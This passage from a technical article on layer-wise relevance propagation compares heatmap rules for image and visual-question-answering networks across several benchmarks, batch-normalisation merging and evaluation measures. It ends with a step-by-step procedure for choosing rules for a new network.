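The test network has four convolution layers for the image and a separate module for the question. It pairs positions in the last feature maps, combines each pair with the question, and passes the result through four fully connected layers. It sums the outputs for all pairs and sends the total through three more fully connected layers to choose one of 28 answers. It answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the researchers tuned the heatmap methods on those correct answers.

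The comparison included LRP-ε with ε = 0.001 and the positive-only rule, each applied throughout the network. It also included two mixtures, the three special rules for the pixels, and merged batch normalisation.

| Last three layers | Four layers on paired positions | Convolutions | Pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | Positive-only | Positive-only | Box | Mass 0.85, rank 0.72 |
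| Positive-only | Positive-only | Positive-only | Positive-only | Mass 0.80, rank 0.69 |
| LRP-ε | Positive-only | Positive-only | Box | Equal to the first row or slightly worse |
| LRP-ε | LRP-ε | Positive-only | Several tried | Consistently worse |
| LRP-ε | LRP-ε | LRP-ε | LRP-ε | Very poor |

A target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average, so a heatmap with equal relevance everywhere would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with a well-chosen reference image but only 0.27 with a black one. Merging batch normalisation did not improve the results.

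The fourth row shows the risk of assigning rules by a layer's name. This network has seven fully connected layers between the image and the answer, and four of them process paired positions rather than the whole image. With such a small ε, LRP-ε is close to the pure rule, and seven is many layers to apply it through. Gradient shattering probably explains the poor result, though the benchmark didn't test that. Restricting LRP-ε to the last three layers avoided most of the damage.

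### Why the positive-only rule did so well

The positive-only rule's first place here is surprising, because it gave nearly the same heatmap for every class in the tests of class sensitivity. CLEVR-XAI could not confirm that this convergence harms the explanations in its 12-layer network.

A later test on the same benchmark, in the supplement to *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, suggests another interpretation. It compares the heatmaps for the predicted answer and a random other answer. For the positive-only rule with the box rule at the pixels, their similarity was 0.99 on the simple questions, where 1 means identical. The rule is therefore as insensitive to the answer here as it was on photographs, even though it finds the right object.

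Both results can hold because the networks differ in where they select relevant features. In an image classifier, most layers compute the same features whichever class one explains, and the last layer weights them for each class. In the question-answering network, the question has already changed the hidden activations before the last layers compute the answer. A rule that follows strong activations downward will therefore reach the object in question, even if its result is the same whether one explains "metal" or "rubber". CLEVR-XAI is good evidence for networks with this kind of built-in selection, but it provides little evidence on whether a rule can separate a cat from a dog in an ordinary classifier.

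The measures also favour unsigned maps. They need one non-negative number per pixel, so for each method the researchers reported whichever of their ten ways to combine the colour channels scored best. For LRP's mass accuracy, that was the sum of the squared channel values. Squaring makes negative relevance on the target count towards the score and gives the strongest pixels extra weight. In the eight-pixel example, it raises the even heatmap's score from 0.67 to 0.80. An accuracy of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the relevance lies on the object.

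The choice of channel pooling can reverse the ranking. The supplement reports these scores for the simple questions when pooling uses the largest channel value instead of the sum of squares.

| Rule at the pixels | Batch normalisation | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Separate | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Box | Merged | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Positive-only | Separate | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Positive-only | Merged | 0.38 | 0.63 |

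The box rule now has the lower mass accuracy unless batch normalisation is merged. The rank accuracies stay close to the original 0.72 and 0.69. However, CLEVR-XAI had already used the largest channel value for rank accuracy, so the agreement is not evidence that this measure is less sensitive to pooling.

### When the known answer is wrong

The ground truth in such a task marks the part of the image the network should use. If the network relies on other parts, an accurate heatmap gets a low score. One CLEVR-XAI question was about the colour of a rubber ball. The ball was yellow, but the network answered "brown", and the heatmaps highlighted a brown cylinder. Every method scored zero on that question, including those that had exposed the mistake.

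For this reason, the researchers scored only correct answers. But the network can also answer correctly using cues outside the object's mask, such as a shadow that reveals its shape. As a check, the researchers looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. On these, LRP's mass accuracy rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.87, so shadows and similar cues probably matter little here.

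The score also depends on the network's confidence. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.90 when the predicted answer's probability was above 0.99999. Comparing rules on one network avoids the differences in confidence that affect comparisons between networks.

### Circles against squares

The correct explanation can also include negative relevance, as in the 65 × 65-pixel images of frames that Mamalakis and colleagues used to show the problem with zero-valued pixels. If the network classifies an image as having more area covered by square frames, every pixel of a square frame has positive relevance, every pixel of a circular frame has negative relevance, and background pixels have zero relevance, taking a blank image as the baseline.

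The network has three convolution layers, each followed by max pooling, and three fully connected layers. After training on 450,000 images, it was right more than 99% of the time. The researchers measured the correlation between each heatmap and the true pattern.

| Fully connected layers | Convolution layers | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Pure rule | Positive-only | 0.8–0.9 |
| Pure rule | Positive-only, with the flat rule at the bottom | About 0.7 |
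| Pure rule | Pure rule | 0.5–0.6 |
| Positive-only | Positive-only | 0.1–0.2 |

These values come from a few example images. Mamalakis and colleagues report that the same methods performed best and worst over many samples, but they don't give the values.

The uniform positive-only rule comes last by a wide margin. It finds all the frames and gives the background zero relevance, but it marks the frames of both shapes as positive. One example image has 270 pixels in square frames and 180 in circular ones. A heatmap with exactly 1 on every frame pixel, whatever the shape, would have a correlation of only 0.19 with the signed truth. For a second image, with 255 square and 342 circular pixels, the correlation would be 0.14. These figures match the rule's actual scores, so the missing signs can account for nearly all of its failure.

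The problem is easier to see in explanations of the rejected class. The network's score for that class was negative, so the uniform positive-only rule gave every frame negative relevance. The composite gave positive relevance to the frames that supported the rejected class and negative relevance to the others. This result is the clearest experimental support for keeping a signed rule in the fully connected layers.

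The composite also beat the pure rule, whose maps had the right signs but were noisy. In the same researchers' network for counting atmospheric rivers, which has eight convolution layers, the pure rule's maps were too noisy to interpret, while the composite's still showed recognisable wind patterns. The maps could only be compared visually because that task has no known answer, but the result fits the argument that noise grows with depth.

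The signed truth also has a weakness, because it comes from the task and not from the trained network, and a network can compare two areas in more than one way. A network that estimated area from the outlines of the frames could be just as accurate, and its correct heatmap would mark the outlines. With 99% accuracy, this concern is smaller than on photographs, but it remains, so a difference between scores of 0.8 and 0.9 isn't enough to prefer one rule over another.

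### Several measures on the same network

Studies are hard to compare because they differ in task, network and measure all at once. The supplement to *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* applies several measures to the same heatmaps. The table shows its results for VGG-16 on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, with batch normalisation merged. The two composites use LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and no special rule at the input pixels.

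| Measure | Positive-only throughout | Composite, α = 1 | Composite, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel removal, area over the curve (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.26 | **0.27** |
| Mass accuracy (higher is better) | 0.34 | 0.40 | **0.44** |
| Rank accuracy (higher is better) | 0.41 | **0.47** | 0.41 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.68 | **0.86** |
| Similarity to a random class's heatmap (lower is better) | 1.00 | **0.49** | 0.64 |
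| Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | **0.20** | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Each column has the best score at least once. The split between mass and rank accuracy probably has the same cause as in the eight-pixel example. With α = 2, relevance concentrates on a few strong pixels, which raises the mass on the object. The object's remaining pixels then get little relevance and rank below background pixels.

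The last two rows are best read together. A heatmap that is identical for every class can't change much when a slight alteration of the image shifts the balance between classes, so the uniform rule's stability partly reflects its insensitivity to class. On ImageNet, the gap in stability between the first two columns almost disappears, at 0.18 and 0.21, while the similarity between classes is still 1.00 and 0.54, so there is very little reason to prefer the uniform rule on that dataset.

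The results depend on the network as much as on the measure. On DenseNet-161, which connects each layer to many later ones, the uniform positive-only rule had the best pixel-removal score of the three on VOC, 0.23 against 0.22 and 0.21. On ResNet-18, all three scores were within 0.01 of each other. The advantage of composites in pixel removal is therefore small and doesn't hold on every network, whereas their advantage in telling classes apart appears on all seven networks in the study.

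The supplement also reports faithfulness correlation, which is the correlation between the total relevance of a random group of pixels and the change in score when those pixels are replaced. On VGG-16 it is between 0.03 and 0.05 for all three sets of rules, too close to zero to help choose among them.

The table also shows how much the settings chosen by an automatic search depend on the measure it optimises. Optimising for stability would select the column that ignores the class, and optimising for sparseness would select the one with the sharpest dots, whether or not they explain the network better.

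### What merging batch normalisation changes

The same supplement gives every score twice, once with batch normalisation as a separate layer and once with it merged into the neighbouring layer. The values below are for VOC, before and after merging.

| Network | Rules | Pixel removal | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Positive-only throughout | 0.21 → 0.22 | 0.33 → 0.34 |
| VGG-16 | Composite, α = 1 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
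| EfficientNet-B0 | Composite, α = 1 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.30 → 0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Composite, α = 2 | 0.18 → 0.11 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| DenseNet-161 | Positive-only throughout | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0.11 → 0.35 |
| DenseNet-161 | Composite, α = 1 | 0.17 → 0.22 | 0.34 → 0.36 |

On DenseNet-161, merging helps far more than switching among the three sets of rules. On VGG-16 it helps a little. On EfficientNet-B0 it makes the results for α = 2 worse, and the supplement doesn't explain why. That network's activation function lets negative values through, which causes problems for LRP-αβ in general, but this alone doesn't explain why merging makes the results worse.

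DenseNets need an extra step, because their batch normalisation comes before a ReLU and the convolution comes after it. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* swaps the first two. With mean μ, standard deviation s, scale g and shift d, the normalised value is zero when the input equals

t = μ − d s / g

If the scale is positive, one can therefore replace every input below t with t first and normalise afterwards. With the earlier values μ = −0.9, s = 2, g = 4 and d = −1, t is −0.4. An input of 0.1 stays unchanged and normalises to 1. An input of −1 becomes −0.4 and normalises to 0, the same result as normalising first and then applying the ReLU. Batch normalisation then comes directly before the convolution, so the two can be merged.

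For a negative scale, the inputs to replace are those above t. In the 2022 version of the paper, this condition has −t in place of t, which gives wrong outputs. With g = −4 and d = 3, t is 0.6, and an input of 0.1 should normalise to 1, but the printed condition turns it into 0. Comparing the logits before and after merging would reveal the error. The merged convolution can also receive negative inputs, such as the −0.4 above, so LRP-γ has to enlarge positive contributions there instead of positive weights.

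Zero padding causes another complication when batch normalisation comes before the convolution. The padded zeros are not shifted, so the merged bias varies with position. In the supplement's example, a 2 × 2 filter of ones with a shift of 1 needs a bias of 4 in the middle of the map, 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners. A standard convolution layer has only one bias per filter, so the code has to add these position-dependent biases separately.

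### Where the winner changes

The table lists the best setting for each task and measure, with the score of the nearest alternative that the study reports in figures.

| Task and network | Measure | Fully connected layers | Convolution layers | First layer | Score | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenes, question-answering network | Mass accuracy | Positive-only | Positive-only | Box | 0.85 | 0.80 |
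| Circles and squares, small network | Correlation with signed truth | Pure rule | Positive-only | Positive-only | 0.8–0.9 | About 0.7 |
| VOC, VGG-16 | Pixel removal | LRP-ε | α = 2 | α = 2 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| VOC, VGG-16 | Rank accuracy | LRP-ε | Positive-only | Positive-only | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| VOC, VGG-16 | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Positive-only | Positive-only | Positive-only | 0.20 | 0.51 |
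| Axolotls, VGG-16 | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Pure rule | ε = 1.0 above, γ = 0.27 below | Box | 243 | 251 |
| Axolotls, VGG-16 | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pure rule | ε = 1.0 above, γ = 0.14 below | Box | 629 | 605 |

Most of the disagreement concerns the fully connected layers. There, the positive-only rule scores better on measures that ignore signs or test only stability, and a signed rule scores better when the signs or the class matter. Users usually know which of these matters to them, so they can choose a rule despite the disagreement.

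In the convolutions, the best-scoring choice in every test favours positive contributions in at least the lower layers, and the pure rule never comes first. It is unclear how strongly to favour positive contributions, because no study compares γ, α = 1 and α = 2 on the same images and the gaps between neighbouring settings are small. There is even less evidence on the first layer. On the circles and squares, adding the flat rule there lowered the correlation from 0.8–0.9 to about 0.7, but those figures come from a few images. On the synthetic scenes, the box rule had a higher mass accuracy than the positive-only rule at the pixels, but changing the colour pooling reversed their order.

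### Choosing rules for a new network

These tests suggest the following procedure, which takes a day or two for a typical image classifier.

1. Merge batch normalisation and confirm that the logits stay the same.
2. Decide what the heatmap is for. Finding where the evidence lies, weighing evidence for and against a class, and looking for reliance on the background call for different measures.
3. Prepare three or four candidates. For a ReLU network, use LRP-ε with a small ε in the last few layers and compare the positive-only rule, γ = 0.25 and α = 2, β = 1 in the convolutions, with the box rule at the pixels. Add the uniform positive-only rule and the pure rule as controls.
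4. Explain two classes on images that contain both objects. Drop any candidate that gives nearly the same map for both.
5. Run pixel removal on a few hundred images from many classes, in both orders and with two kinds of filling. Include a random order as a control. Tune settings on half of the images and report scores on the other half.
6. If negative relevance matters, remove only the most negative patches. The logit should rise. If it doesn't, the blue regions aren't reliable evidence against the class.
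7. If the remaining candidates differ by less than the scores vary between random halves of the images, choose the one with the fewest settings. Publish the rule for each layer, the treatment of batch normalisation and the channel pooling with the heatmaps.
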